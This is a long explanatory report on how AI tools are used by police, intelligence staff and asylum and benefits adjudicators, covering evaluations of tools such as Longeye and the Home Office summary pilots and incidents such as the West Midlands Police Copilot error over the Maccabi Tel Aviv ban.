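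## Assistants now used by police, intelligence agencies and adjudicators

Several agencies now use AI assistants on live cases, but none appears to have published a test of an assistant on closed cases in which the first suspect turned out to be innocent. Their evaluations mostly record how much time a tool saved, whether staff liked it and how often its text was wrong.

### A detective's search tool

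Longeye is an American tool that searches and organises the evidence in a case. According to The Indiana Lawyer's *Detectives test out a potential crime-fighting partner*, a republished Washington Post story, 35 law enforcement agencies are in the early stages of adopting it. Detectives upload documents, phone data, audio and video for a case, and Longeye draws only on those files. It can produce timelines, maps and spreadsheets, and pick out key moments from hundreds of hours of calls. Each piece of analysis links to its source.

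Suppose the detective in the warehouse case has arrested the former employee and uploads 200 hours of the man's phone calls from jail. The detective asks the tool for every passage in which the man talks about the fire, and it returns nine, each with a link. In one, the man tells his brother he is glad the place burned down. The detective follows the link, hears him say it and puts it in the report.

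The quotation is accurate, but a man with a grudge might well say this whether or not he had set the fire. In another call, he asks his sister if she remembers which film they watched that night. This call points to an alibi, but he doesn't mention the fire, so the search could easily miss it. A search for anything about where he was that night would be much more likely to find it. Neither search could find the van if the detective had not uploaded the camera footage. Keeping the tool off the internet protects the analysis from false information there, but it also limits the tool to what the police chose to collect.

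The main argument for such tools is that detectives cannot read or listen to everything they collect. Lauren Cunningham, a detective in Oklahoma City, used to spend about 20 hours a week listening to murder suspects' calls from jail, and now spends less than five. A colleague used Longeye to translate ten calls into English and found a confession in a child rape case. Oklahoma's prison staff, who monitor nearly 50 million minutes of calls a year, are also testing Longeye. Its analysis of one phone revealed a planned assault on a prisoner, which officers prevented.

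Longeye's founder, Guillaume Delépine, says the tool has processed 25 million files in 2026 and done 34 years' worth of detective work. If a working year has 2,000 hours, that is about ten seconds of detective work per file. Detectives would probably never have opened many of these files, and even an incomplete search of those files is an improvement.

These successes are still weak evidence about whether assistants keep investigators fixed on a first theory. If a search finds a confession but misses an alibi, the detective notices only the confession. The story gives no figure for missed passages, and most of the cases have not yet reached a verdict. The translated confession has made a guilty plea likely, and if there is one, a court may never examine the translation closely.

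Defence lawyers could search the same recordings with a different question. Longeye offers public defenders a discount, and Marc Caudel, a private defence investigator, has begun testing it. But Cunningham thinks police would probably not have to disclose their use of Longeye, because it would count as internal work product. The defence might then receive the nine passages without learning what the detective had asked the tool to find.

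### Reports drafted from body cameras

Police also use AI to write the first account of an incident. Axon's Draft One turns audio from an officer's body camera into a written report. KGTV's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (September 2026) described a small but growing number of Michigan departments using AI this way.

Critics say that Draft One can insert bias and summarise events inaccurately. Axon replies that officers remain the authors and must review, edit and approve every word. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, has banned local police from using AI-generated reports because it fears damaging errors. Utah and California require police to disclose when generative AI helped to write a report, although these laws may not cover a search tool like Longeye.

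A report drafted from audio could put an early theory into the file without inventing anything. If an officer says at the scene that the former employee must have done it, the microphone records the remark and the draft could include it. The camera may also show an unlocked gate that nobody mentions, which the draft would leave out. The officer can add the gate, but has to remember it while reading a finished account that already makes sense. Prosecutors, and any software they use to draft charges, would then start from that report.

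### Risks in British policing

*Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 tasks that language models could perform for police in England and Wales within five years. Police forces are already trying out many of them. The paper also identifies 17 risks and explains how each could cause a case to go ahead or stop wrongly.

One of the tasks is to find corroboration, meaning passages in different witness statements that support each other, but none of the listed tasks is to find contradictions. Suppose two people living near the warehouse both saw a man in a dark jacket, one at 1 a.m. and the other at 3 a.m. A tool that looked only for corroboration could report the jacket and omit the two-hour gap. Calder and colleagues warn that a badly designed prompt could cause omissions in the corroboration task.

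In another task, which comes closer to testing the case, the tool would list the legal elements of an offence that a witness statement does not yet cover. This could stop detectives from charging someone on thin evidence, but it would not prompt them to consider other suspects, because a detective trying to prove arson needs to know which elements are missing whether the suspect is the former employee or the owner.

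Language models could also make witnesses seem to agree more than they do. Officers who attend the same incident often write similar statements, and Calder and colleagues fear that a model could make those statements nearly identical. They worry mainly that defence lawyers would then suggest collusion. A detective could instead mistake the shared wording for independent confirmation, much as the Jessops' revised time appeared to confirm what the dentist had said.

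Errors can also accumulate when one tool's output becomes another's input. A model might translate an interview, turn the translation into a statement and then use the statement in a case summary. If each of the three steps kept 90% of the facts that weakened the case, the summary would omit about 27% of them. In England and Wales, 73% of cases in magistrates' courts and 61% in the Crown Court end in guilty pleas. After a guilty plea, a judge may sentence the defendant based on the summary, without a trial that could expose its mistakes.

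Calder and colleagues describe possible failures but not how often they happen. They cite a trial by Hertfordshire Constabulary of ADA, a tool that turns interviews into witness statements. One statement described "a woman of average height and brown hair", although nobody had described her in the interview. The evaluators compared ADA's statements with statements written by people, but the two sets came from different interviews, so they could not count the facts that ADA left out and an officer would have kept.

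The researchers acknowledge that omissions can matter less when a tool does something new. If police would need weeks to search a large amount of video for a person on a bicycle, finding some of the relevant frames is better than finding none. This is a good reason to search, as long as nobody later treats an empty result as proof that no cyclist was there.

### Warnings from American intelligence staff

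There are public warnings about assistants for intelligence analysts, but apparently no published trial on working analysts. In June 2026 *Studies in Intelligence*, a CIA journal, published *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, a research note by Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University. Pfaff argues that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative, so analysts may give them too much weight. Pfaff also warns that language models generate many convincing but wrong hypotheses.

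The note presents Pfaff's own views and contains no data. The experiment with physicians supports the first warning, because a citation made them far more likely to accept wrong advice. Pfaff's claim that AI cannot think or generate new knowledge is dated, but neither warning depends on it.

The second warning is harder to assess, because Heuer's method also starts with a list of hypotheses, most of which must be wrong. A long list is useful if analysts can tell which explanations the evidence supports. They may have to work that out themselves, because models performed poorly at evaluating sources in the University of New Hampshire research.

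Pfaff also expects models to steer analysts towards the most common interpretation. In 2002 the most common interpretation in American intelligence was that Iraq had active weapons programmes. An assistant that summarised the agencies' reports would have found that assumption in many of them, and might have presented its repetition as agreement among the reports.

To reduce these risks, Pfaff recommends that analysts mark what AI contributed and describe the prompts they used. This would show readers some narrow questions, such as a request only for signs of a hidden weapons programme. Pfaff also recommends using several models together with human judgement, and keeping requirements for dissent and alternative analysis. Xiao and Yu found that models from different developers respond very differently to a user's guess, so using several might help, but not if they all receive the same narrow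 question.

The intelligence staff of the US Air Force's 55th Wing write in Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* that language models' ability to summarise everything the agencies know about a topic is too powerful to ignore. But they ask how anyone could verify that such a summary meets Directive 203, the US standards for intelligence analysis, and they propose no test. In asking this, they mention objectivity, political independence and traceability to sources, but not the standard on analysing alternatives.

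### The Home Office pilots

The most detailed public evaluation of a deployed assistant comes from Britain's Home Office, which decides asylum claims. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) gives the results of 2024 pilots of two tools. One summarises interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. The other searches the department's information on conditions in claimants' countries and summarises what it finds.

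| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Staff with the tool | 60, then 45 in a second phase | 50 |
| Staff without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Surveyed users who would continue | 65% | 54% |

The pilots were small, and the Home Office chose the offices because they were available. Staff reported their own times. The survey about summaries had only 26 respondents, because the Home Office excluded the second phase after six people replied. Of those 26, 77% said the summaries helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought the summaries contained the right amount of information.

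Technical specialists checked all the summaries and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete before caseworkers saw any. This protected claimants, but it meant the pilot could not show how caseworkers handle faulty summaries. The Home Office found that, with the faulty summaries removed, a similar proportion of decisions passed its quality checks with and without the tool.

The quality checks may also have been too unreliable to detect a modest effect. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI) found serious weaknesses in them in *An inspection of asylum casework*. Senior caseworkers carried out second checks, meant to assess the technical specialists' work. In the year to March 2025, which covered the pilots, only 28% of these second checks on decisions produced a satisfactory score.

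None of the caseworkers the Home Office interviewed felt that a summary had influenced their decision. This is weak evidence, because people often don't notice such influence. In Zhou and colleagues' study, for example, some witnesses blamed their own memory when a chatbot added plausible details. The designers of the Home Office pilot left references to the transcript out of the summaries to keep the pilot simple, so a caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search the transcript for its source.

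### How one omission could decide a claim

Asylum decisions often depend on whether the caseworker believes the claimant. In a hypothetical case, a man from Iran says police detained him for twelve days after a protest. He first says they arrested him in March, then says it was April. His description of the detention centre's layout matches a report he is unlikely to have read.

Suppose the caseworker initially thinks the account is as likely to be true as false. The conflicting dates are four times as likely in a false account as in a true one, and the accurate description is six times as likely in a true account as in a false one. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the caseworker's belief should depend on the summary as follows.

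| What the summary includes | Belief that the account is true |
|---|---|
| The conflicting dates and the description | 60% |
| Only the description | 86% |
| Only the conflicting dates | 20% |

A caseworker deciding whether the account was more likely true than false would believe the man after reading the first summary but not after reading the third. Leaving an inconsistency out of a summary can also change the decision. If the description were only three times as probable in a true account as in a false one, the full evidence would give a 43% probability that the account was true. Leaving out the conflicting dates would raise that to 75%.

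The conflicting dates may also have an innocent explanation. The Iranian month of Farvardin runs from about 21 March to 20 April, so the man may have converted the same date in two ways. A caseworker who had read only that police arrested him "in spring" would not know to ask him about the conflict.

A caseworker who also reads the transcript should find the missing fact. But the summary might already have given them a first theory, and participants in O'Brien and Ellsworth's experiment tended to keep their first theory despite contrary evidence.

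### Checks since the rollout

According to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, the Home Office gave all asylum decision-makers a policy search tool from July 2025 and a summary tool from April 2026. Both use GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Open Rights Group campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, but it drew much of its evidence from ministers' answers and freedom of information requests.

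Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026. The campaign group Open Rights Group estimates that this was about 0.3% of the cases processed, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. In the first review, 22% of the summaries failed. The specialists reviewed 56 summaries a second time, and 30 of them failed, or 15% of the original sample.

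Open Rights Group points out that both rates are well above the pilot's 9%, though the comparison is rough because the Home Office seems to have used a different standard. In the newer checks, a summary fails if specialists judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score it 2 or below for consistency, according to the department's explanation quoted in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026).

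The specialists also score relevance, which includes whether the summary omitted the most important facts from the interview, but a poor relevance score does not by itself make a summary fail. The summary that left out the Iranian man's description of the detention centre could therefore pass, because it would be consistent with the transcript and would help a caseworker get their bearings. A specialist who noticed the omission might still fail it as not useful, but the rules do not require this. In the pilot, by contrast, specialists removed summaries with missing information.

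The department's inbox for caseworkers to report problems received only seven reports in four months. Illingworth rightly treats the low number as evidence of the inbox's limits rather than of the summaries' accuracy. Caseworkers can only report faults they notice, and omissions are hard to notice. Claimants would be more likely to notice omissions, but the Home Office does not tell them that it uses AI on their claims or show them the summaries.

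The policy search tool gets less scrutiny. Anna Turley, the minister responsible, confirmed in August 2026 that testing had ended. The Home Office designed the tool to find and summarise country policy notes and country information requests. If those documents leave out a report on the detention centre, the tool's answer probably will too.

### Whether caseworkers read the transcript

In Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), a Home Office spokesperson says that trained caseworkers decide asylum claims and use the tools only to navigate interview records and policy information. Ministers have said that caseworkers still read every document. However, *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) says that caseworkers do not have to check the AI's text against its source. Both statements could be true, since a caseworker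 can read a whole transcript without comparing it with the summary.

Illingworth argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the transcript. The figures give this some support. A saving of 23 minutes, or 32%, implies that reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without the tool and about 49 with it. But the argument goes too far, because the summary could also make the full transcript quicker to read. Some users said it reminded them of the basis of a claim. The Home Office could check whether caseworkers still read the full transcript by recording which pages they open and for how long.

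Working conditions make careful checking less likely. In ICIBI's July 2025 survey of 252 decision-makers, 84% said senior managers prioritised the quantity of their work, and only 2% said quality. Inspectors also found evidence that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters, although the Home Office does not permit Copilot for this work. The pilots provide no evidence of how those tools affected decisions.

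According to a legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group and quoted by the Electronic Immigration Network, both tools create new text instead of indexing existing text. Indexing might be the safer way to save time, and highlighting sped up reading in Nielsen and colleagues' trial. A caseworker moving between highlighted answers would at least see the conflicting dates in the man's own words if the tool marked them, and might notice other answers nearby.

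It is also unclear whether the time saved on transcripts has made the system faster. Open Rights Group calculates that the Home Office made about 42% fewer initial decisions per month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision rose by 29%. Staffing and the mix of claims also affect these figures, so the summary tool may have had nothing to do with the slowdown, but saving time on a transcript evidently does not guarantee quicker decisions.

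### Unemployment appeals in Nevada

Nevada uses a language model for a task closer to judging. When someone appeals against a decision on unemployment benefits, a human referee holds a hearing. Google's system then analyses the transcript and recommends whether the person should receive benefits, according to Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, objects that claimants cannot opt out and may not know that AI drafted the decision.

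In its submission to NASCIO (2025), an association of state technology officials, Nevada argues that delayed appeals cause hardship because the outcome often determines whether people can pay for basic needs. The state expects the assistant to apply the law more consistently and give referees more time for difficult questions of interpretation.

Consistency would help claimants whose result now depends on which referee they get. But a model biased by default toward one outcome would also be consistent, and its bias could affect every appeal in the state, while an unusually harsh referee affects only their own cases.

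Nevada had considered using the tool since summer 2024, but The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that lower than desired accuracy rates prolonged the rollout. The state was right to wait, but if accuracy is measured against referees' past decisions, a tool could score well by repeating their mistakes. An overall rate could also hide a bias against claimants, since a tool that wrongly refused ten people in a hundred would score the same as one that wrongly refused five and wrongly paid five.

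Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* objects that the tool will save time only if referees skim its work. This is partly right, but a referee could read the whole transcript carefully and still save time on writing. A referee who reads the tool's recommendation first, however, is in a similar position to the second FBI examiner in the Mayfield case, who already knew a colleague's conclusion. Referees could avoid this by recording their own provisional decision before opening the tool's draft.

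### What the evaluations counted

The table compares what users and evaluators reported about the tools. It leaves out Nevada's because the meaning of its accuracy rate is unclear.

| Tool | What they measured | What they learned about missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Longeye | Hours saved and files processed | No count of relevant passages missed |
| ADA | Writing quality, productivity and users' views | No comparison with officers' statements from the same interviews |
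| Asylum summaries, pilot | Time, users' views, decision quality and faulty summaries | Missing information counted together with inaccuracies in the 9% |
| Asylum summaries, live use | Usefulness, consistency and relevance | Omissions scored under relevance, but a low score cannot fail a summary |
| Asylum policy search, pilot | Time, users' views and decision quality | Users thought the information sufficient for 82% of queries |

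None of these results includes a count of missed alternative explanations. The Home Office came closest to counting contrary evidence, because its specialists looked for missing facts. But the published figures do not show whether the omitted facts supported or undermined the claimant, so readers cannot use them to check for a bias towards refusal.

User satisfaction is a particularly poor substitute. The 82% figure for policy search shows that caseworkers usually got an answer that seemed complete, but a caseworker who has not read the country note cannot know what the answer left out. The detective in the warehouse case would probably also be satisfied with nine accurate quotations about the fire.

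Time savings can still benefit the people under investigation. A prisoner avoided an assault because software examined a phone that staff would not have had time to search, and a faster appeal can help someone pay the rent. A mistaken summary might also do less harm than an exhausted caseworker who skims the transcript. To compare those risks, an evaluation would need to count what people miss both with and without the tool.

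The Home Office told WIRED in October 2026 that it would publish updated evaluations. Bot Mutiny reports that the borders inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing topics for next year's inspections. The Home Office could start by publishing the relevance scores it already has and stating whether each important omission would have helped or harmed the claimant.

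## West Midlands Police and other incidents

The fullest public account of an AI error entering a police assessment concerns a football match in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv with no visiting supporters in the ground. Birmingham's safety advisory group, in which the council, the police and others discuss the risks of an event, had advised Villa not to give Maccabi's fans any tickets.

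West Midlands Police had recommended the ban. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, Sir Andy Cooke (2026), then the chief inspector of constabulary, used about 200 documents and 20 interviews to reconstruct how the force came to make that recommendation. His letter to the home secretary, dated 14 January 2026, gave preliminary views on the force's assessment and did not judge the conduct of individual officers.

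### From a video call to a ban

The force originally planned for Maccabi's fans to attend. On 1 October, the head of its football unit spoke by video to Dutch commanders who had policed Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024, when there was serious disorder. The force changed its mind after that call and after reading official Dutch reports.

| Date in 2025 | What happened | What Cooke found |
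|---|---|---|
| 1 October | Video call with Dutch police | Nobody recorded it, and the officer threw away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email |
| 7 October | First oral briefing to the advisory group | Accurate in substance, apart from one officer's remark about how many flags fans had burned |
| 10 October | Letter from the police to the group's chair | Inaccurate in places and one-sided about who did what in Amsterdam |
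| 16 October | Second oral briefing, after which the group advised against any away tickets | Did not repeat the letter's errors |
| 24 October | Written report for a fresh review of the ban | Repeated errors from the letter and added more |

The errors were mainly in the two written documents, both of which the police produced when asked to justify the ban. The group's chair wrote on 9 October that the proposal had met with "challenge" and asked for a clearer rationale, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the report of an inquiry by MPs. The gold commander, the officer in overall charge of the operation, replied the next day with the first document. After the advice of 16 October drew heavy public criticism, the chair asked for the evidence in writing, and the silver commander, who planned the policing, wrote the second.

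In O'Brien's experiments, students who expected to persuade others became more committed to the view that their suspect was guilty. Something similar may have happened in Birmingham, but there is no way to know what the police would have written if nobody had objected.

### The eight statements

Cooke listed eight inaccurate statements in the report of 24 October.

| What the police wrote | What Cooke found |
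|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in the UK against West Ham in November 2023 | The match never took place |
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch police gave the figure as 1,200, and said they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris |
| More than 200 of the travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The police had merged several sources and presented the result as fact |
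| 500–600 fans apparently targeted Muslim communities | Fans had targeted individual Muslims and pro-Palestinians, but not residential areas |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police knew of one flag pulled down, and official reports recorded three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | An official report mentioned one assault on one driver, as well as damage to other vehicles |
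| They threw members of the public into the river | Someone had thrown a Maccabi fan into a canal |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing |

Every statement except the one about the West Ham match made the disorder look worse, or the fans more dangerous, than the evidence justified. If the police had only been careless, some of their mistakes would probably have favoured the fans. But several of these seven statements could have come from a single exaggerated account, so they are not seven independent signs of bias.

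The claim about the river exaggerated the incident and also misrepresented who was in danger. According to the Dutch police, the people who threw the Maccabi fan into the canal were apparently part of a pro-Palestinian group. The incident was evidence that visiting fans might need protection in Birmingham, but West Midlands Police presented it as evidence that the fans were a threat to the city.

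Even an accurate quotation could mislead. The force relied heavily on a remark by Dutch police that they would never want Maccabi to play in Amsterdam again. The Dutch police confirmed the remark to the Home Affairs Committee, but explained that they had meant the disorder involving both fans and locals. They would want to avoid a repeat whichever group had attacked the other, so the remark did little to show which was the greater danger, much as the phone record in the warehouse case did little to show who started the fire.

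### Why the inspector found confirmation bias

Cooke concluded that confirmation bias about the fans' behaviour had influenced both the force's choice of a ban and how strongly it argued for one. He based this on the exaggerations and several other grounds.

West Midlands Police consulted only Dutch police. Asking a force that has policed the same fans is normal practice, but the Amsterdam match was already known for its disorder, so asking about it was a positive test that was almost certain to succeed. Maccabi had since played elsewhere in Europe. In a House of Commons debate reproduced by Westminster Brief, a speaker named Greece, Ukraine and Denmark as countries where things had gone more peacefully. Calling police in those countries could have shown whether Amsterdam was typical.

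The force also heard too little from people who might have disagreed. It consulted the Community Security Trust, a Jewish charity, whose representative warned that he did not speak for the local community. The police recommended the ban before they consulted local Jewish representatives. The force said it limited contact out of respect for the Jewish holy days. Cooke rejected this explanation because he thought the force had missed opportunities to consult them both before and during the holy days.

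Some material in the written report had bypassed the force's intelligence structure, and the officer responsible for intelligence on the match had no part in preparing it. The force therefore did not properly check everything it relied on.

A later check by the chief constable, Craig Guildford, was also weak. In November, *The Sunday Times* reported that Dutch police did not recognise some of the claims. Guildford defended the officer who had been on the call in a letter to the policing minister (West Midlands Police, 2025), writing that he had discussed the meeting with the officer at length and was satisfied that his account was reliable. That conversation could show whether the officer was consistent, but not whether he had understood the Dutch police correctly. Cooke's inspectors interviewed people on both sides and still could not establish exactly what they had said, partly because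 the notes were gone. As in the Morin case, searching the file later could not make up for the missing record of a conversation.

The speaker in the Commons accused the force of seeking only evidence for the ban it wanted. Cooke's account is less damning, since he found that the force had at first wanted to accommodate the fans. He found no evidence that antisemitism played any part in the recommendation, and no signs of political interference or of malign intent by individual officers. Officers with no wish to exclude the fans could therefore have formed a theory after one call and stopped testing it.

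The theory had some basis. Maccabi fans had taken part in disorder in Amsterdam, and Cooke accepted that the Birmingham match was high-risk. But the police also had intelligence that some people in Birmingham planned to "arm themselves" against the visitors, and the Home Affairs Committee found that the police had played down this danger. A ban might have been defensible on those grounds, but the advisory group would then have been considering how to protect the fans, for example by keeping them apart from everyone else, rather than how to protect the city from them.

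### What Copilot contributed

One of Cooke's interviewees traced the West Ham match to a search with Microsoft Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination". The force was slow to acknowledge this publicly. On 1 December Guildford told MPs the claim had come from "social media scraping". On 6 January he said it had come from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. He corrected this in a letter six days later.

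The Home Affairs Committee concluded that he had not intentionally misled it, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence in January. Others in the force already knew by then. Some forces may soon have to record which sentences come from AI tools, and such a record would have quickly shown that Copilot had been used.

The invented match first appeared in the report that the police wrote after the advice of 16 October, so it did not lead to that advice. The police added it, unchecked, to a case they had already made.

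Copilot's other contributions are harder to rule out as a cause. According to the committee, some of the questionable information about Amsterdam in the letter of 10 October, which preceded the advice, also came from an AI search. The committee relied on confidential evidence and did not say which claims came from the search. Cooke found that the police did not repeat the letter's errors at the meeting on 16 October, but he assumed the commanders still had them in mind when they recommended the ban.

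AI probably did not give the police the idea of a ban. The chair's letter of 9 October already referred to the police's preference for having no away fans. Unless someone had used Copilot earlier in the planning, which neither inquiry reported, it could at most have strengthened that preference.

The report of 24 October could also have helped to keep the ban in place. The chair had described the meeting that day as "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue", and the ban remained afterwards. But the public evidence does not show how much any member relied on the West Ham match or the other false claims. The sentence Cooke quoted mentioned the match only as a previous fixture, without referring to any trouble. The exaggerated claims about Amsterdam probably did much more to support the ban, even though the invented match became the best-known error.

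It is also unclear whether Copilot was responding to the force's theory, because neither Cooke nor the committee published what the user typed. A request for examples of violence by Maccabi fans could have produced one-sided answers, as the request for evidence against the warehouse suspect did. But Copilot could also have invented a match in response to a neutral question about when Maccabi last played in Britain. The case is therefore weak evidence that the assistant was confirmation-amplifying, though it is strong evidence that police can pass on an AI error without checking it.

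### The later inquiries

The final inspection report, published in September 2026, repeated the finding about Copilot and recommended that chief constables put robust quality checks on any intelligence or risk assessment produced with AI, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). West Midlands Police says it no longer allows AI in similar intelligence work. This restriction should prevent another invented match from Copilot, but it would not stop an officer from exaggerating what a foreign colleague said on a call.

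The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog for England and Wales, is still investigating. In an update on 26 August, the IOPC (2026) said it was investigating a senior officer, a staff member and Guildford, who had by then left the force, for possible gross misconduct. It was also investigating two other senior officers for possible misconduct.

The staff member allegedly obtained inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The watchdog says Guildford may have failed to ensure enough scrutiny of the October report. The senior officer, who led the work on that report, allegedly failed to ensure that it was accurate. The watchdog has not decided whether any of the five has a case to answer, and its notices do not mean that disciplinary proceedings will follow.

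These allegations cover several points where someone could have removed a false claim. The person who searched could have looked up the match, the author could have asked for a source, and a senior reader could have questioned it. A final reviewer may assume that someone has already checked a routine detail such as a fixture, so an extra reviewer may catch fewer errors than expected.

### The Derbyshire investigation

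A second British investigation concerns the use of an AI assistant in criminal cases. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026), citing the BBC, reports that the watchdog is investigating a senior detective in Derbyshire Constabulary for alleged gross misconduct. The force voluntarily referred the matter on 23 June 2026 after an internal review, and the investigation began in August.

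The detective allegedly used Copilot to formulate policy decisions, assess and manage risk, and justify decisions during criminal investigations, and is accused of entering sensitive operational and personal information into it. Derbyshire had approved Copilot in May 2025 for tasks such as drafting reports and summarising information, but did not allow officers to enter such data. The investigation covers May 2025 to June 2026, and the watchdog has made no finding.

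Even if true, the allegations would not show that Copilot reinforced a mistaken theory. A detective could break the rules on data and still get useful criticism from an assistant. The published account does not reveal whether Copilot agreed with the detective or suggested anything new, or whether any of the decisions were wrong.

The alleged use of AI to justify decisions is a wider concern because detectives record their reasons partly so that a supervisor or court can test them later. If an officer decided on a hunch and asked an assistant to explain the decision, the record could contain good reasons that had played no part in it. A reviewer would assess the assistant's argument and might never learn about the hunch. This resembles the problem with ACH matrices that did not match the analysts' final conclusions, but reasons written to fit the conclusion would leave no mismatch to notice.

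In a separate case, a British police officer is under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence. According to Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence*, the officer is no longer on frontline duties, and nobody has been arrested. Prosecutors are contacting defence lawyers and courts about cases that might be affected.

### Arrests after face-recognition matches

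Face-recognition software has a longer record of contributing to wrongful arrests. The software compares an image of an unknown person with a database of photographs and returns the most similar faces. If the culprit is not in the database, the software may still return someone who looks like them. A match is therefore a reason to investigate someone but does not prove that they committed the crime.

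In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, who was innocent, for stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched a still from the shop's security video to an old driving-licence photograph of him. Investigators then showed six photographs to a security contractor, who picked Williams. The contractor had seen only the video, not the theft, so this identification added little to the software's match.

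Vagle recounts the arrest of Angela Lipps, who had proof that she was in another state at the time of the fraud. Checking that proof would have tested the face match far better than comparing faces again.

Even a real eyewitness provides weaker evidence after a software match, because the software selects people who look like the culprit. Suppose a witness would pick the culprit from a set of photographs 60% of the time, and an innocent person with an ordinary resemblance 10% of the time. A guilty suspect is then six times as likely to be picked as an innocent one, so if the police thought there was a 50% chance that the suspect was guilty, they should now think it is 86%. If the witness would pick an innocent lookalike found by software 40% of the time, a guilty suspect is only 1.5 times as likely to be picked, and the probability should rise from 50% to only 60%. These numbers are invented,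 but selecting suspects by resemblance does weaken the identification. A detective who treated the match and the witness as independent evidence would be much too confident.

In these arrests, which involved no language model, officers treated a lead from software as an identification and did not make the checks that could have cleared the suspect. Officers could make the same mistake if an assistant named a suspect after reading a case file. The mistake could be harder to notice, because the assistant could give a persuasive explanation that cites page numbers, whereas a face match comes with little more than a photograph and perhaps a score.

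The comparison with face recognition is less useful for understanding cases where detectives already have a working hypothesis when they consult an assistant. In the face-recognition cases, the software supplied the suspect and the police accepted it, which fits automation bias. West Midlands Police already favoured a ban when the West Ham match entered its report, so selective adherence could also explain why nobody questioned the source. Nobody knows whether the force would have checked a Copilot answer more carefully if the answer had described several peaceful matches. Arrests based on face matches also can't show how often a language model would name the wrong person, because the two technologies make different kinds of mistakes.

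### How common such incidents are

These incidents prove that such failures can happen, but a handful of known cases cannot show how often they do, because the number discovered depends on how hard anyone looks. Nobody knows what share of the police reports containing a serious AI error is discovered by outsiders. One proven case would suggest about two such reports in total if outsiders discovered half of them, and about a thousand if they discovered one in a thousand.

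West Midlands Police came under unusually close scrutiny. The ban caused an international controversy, journalists obtained the report and spoke to Dutch police, and MPs and inspectors held inquiries. Even so, more than two months passed between the report and the chief constable's admission that Copilot had supplied the invented match. An invented detail in an ordinary burglary file would be much less likely to be discovered, particularly if the suspect pleaded guilty.

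Official counts can miss the same cases. Dorset Police found no disciplinary proceedings for misuse of AI at work between January 2023 and May 2026. That is some evidence against widespread misconduct that the force knew about. But proceedings begin only after someone notices a problem and treats it as a disciplinary matter. An officer can also follow every rule and still rely on a one-sided summary. Police Professional reported that Alex Murray, who leads the police chiefs' national AI centre, was unaware of any prosecution that had collapsed because of AI misuse, but a prosecution does not collapse if it ends in a wrongful conviction that nobody questions.

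The number of errors is also hard to interpret without the number of uses. Ten serious errors would be alarming if officers had used Copilot for a hundred intelligence reports, but much less so if they had used it for a million. Copilot is available to police across England and Wales through a national agreement with Microsoft, according to the College of Policing's *National training for responsible use of generative AI* (2026). This does not show how many officers use it, or whether they use it to assess evidence or to tidy up emails.

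Incident reports also leave out cases where an assistant helped. If Copilot had listed Maccabi's recent away matches and prompted an officer to call police in Denmark, there would probably have been no inquiry or headline. An assistant's omissions are also less likely to come to light than its inventions, because they leave no false sentence to check.

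## Methods and legal duties for bringing out contrary evidence

Someone has to ask for the evidence an assistant leaves out, or organise the work so that it appears without anyone asking. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, but have tested most of them on volunteers or on language models alone, not on detectives or analysts.

### Evidence for and against each explanation

Most decision aids recommend an answer and then justify it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed an alternative called evaluative AI. The system may rule out unlikely options but need not recommend an answer. The user chooses an explanation to examine, and the system supplies the evidence for and against it.

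Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that gives each piece of evidence a weight. The weight is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio:

weight = log [P(evidence if the hypothesis is true) / P(evidence if it is false)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative one counts against it, and zero means the evidence makes no difference. If the owner and a stranger are equally likely alternatives to the former employee, the invented probabilities in the warehouse matrix give the angry message a weight of +1.6 for the employee hypothesis, the van −1.8 and the phone record 0.

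Le and colleagues asked 302 people whether each of 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. They chose the houses so that the model's predictions were wrong for half of them.

| What people saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| The model's prediction and the evidence on it | 74% | 18% |
| The evidence on that prediction, but not the prediction | 54% | 41% |
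| The evidence on all three prices, but no prediction | 53% | 24% |

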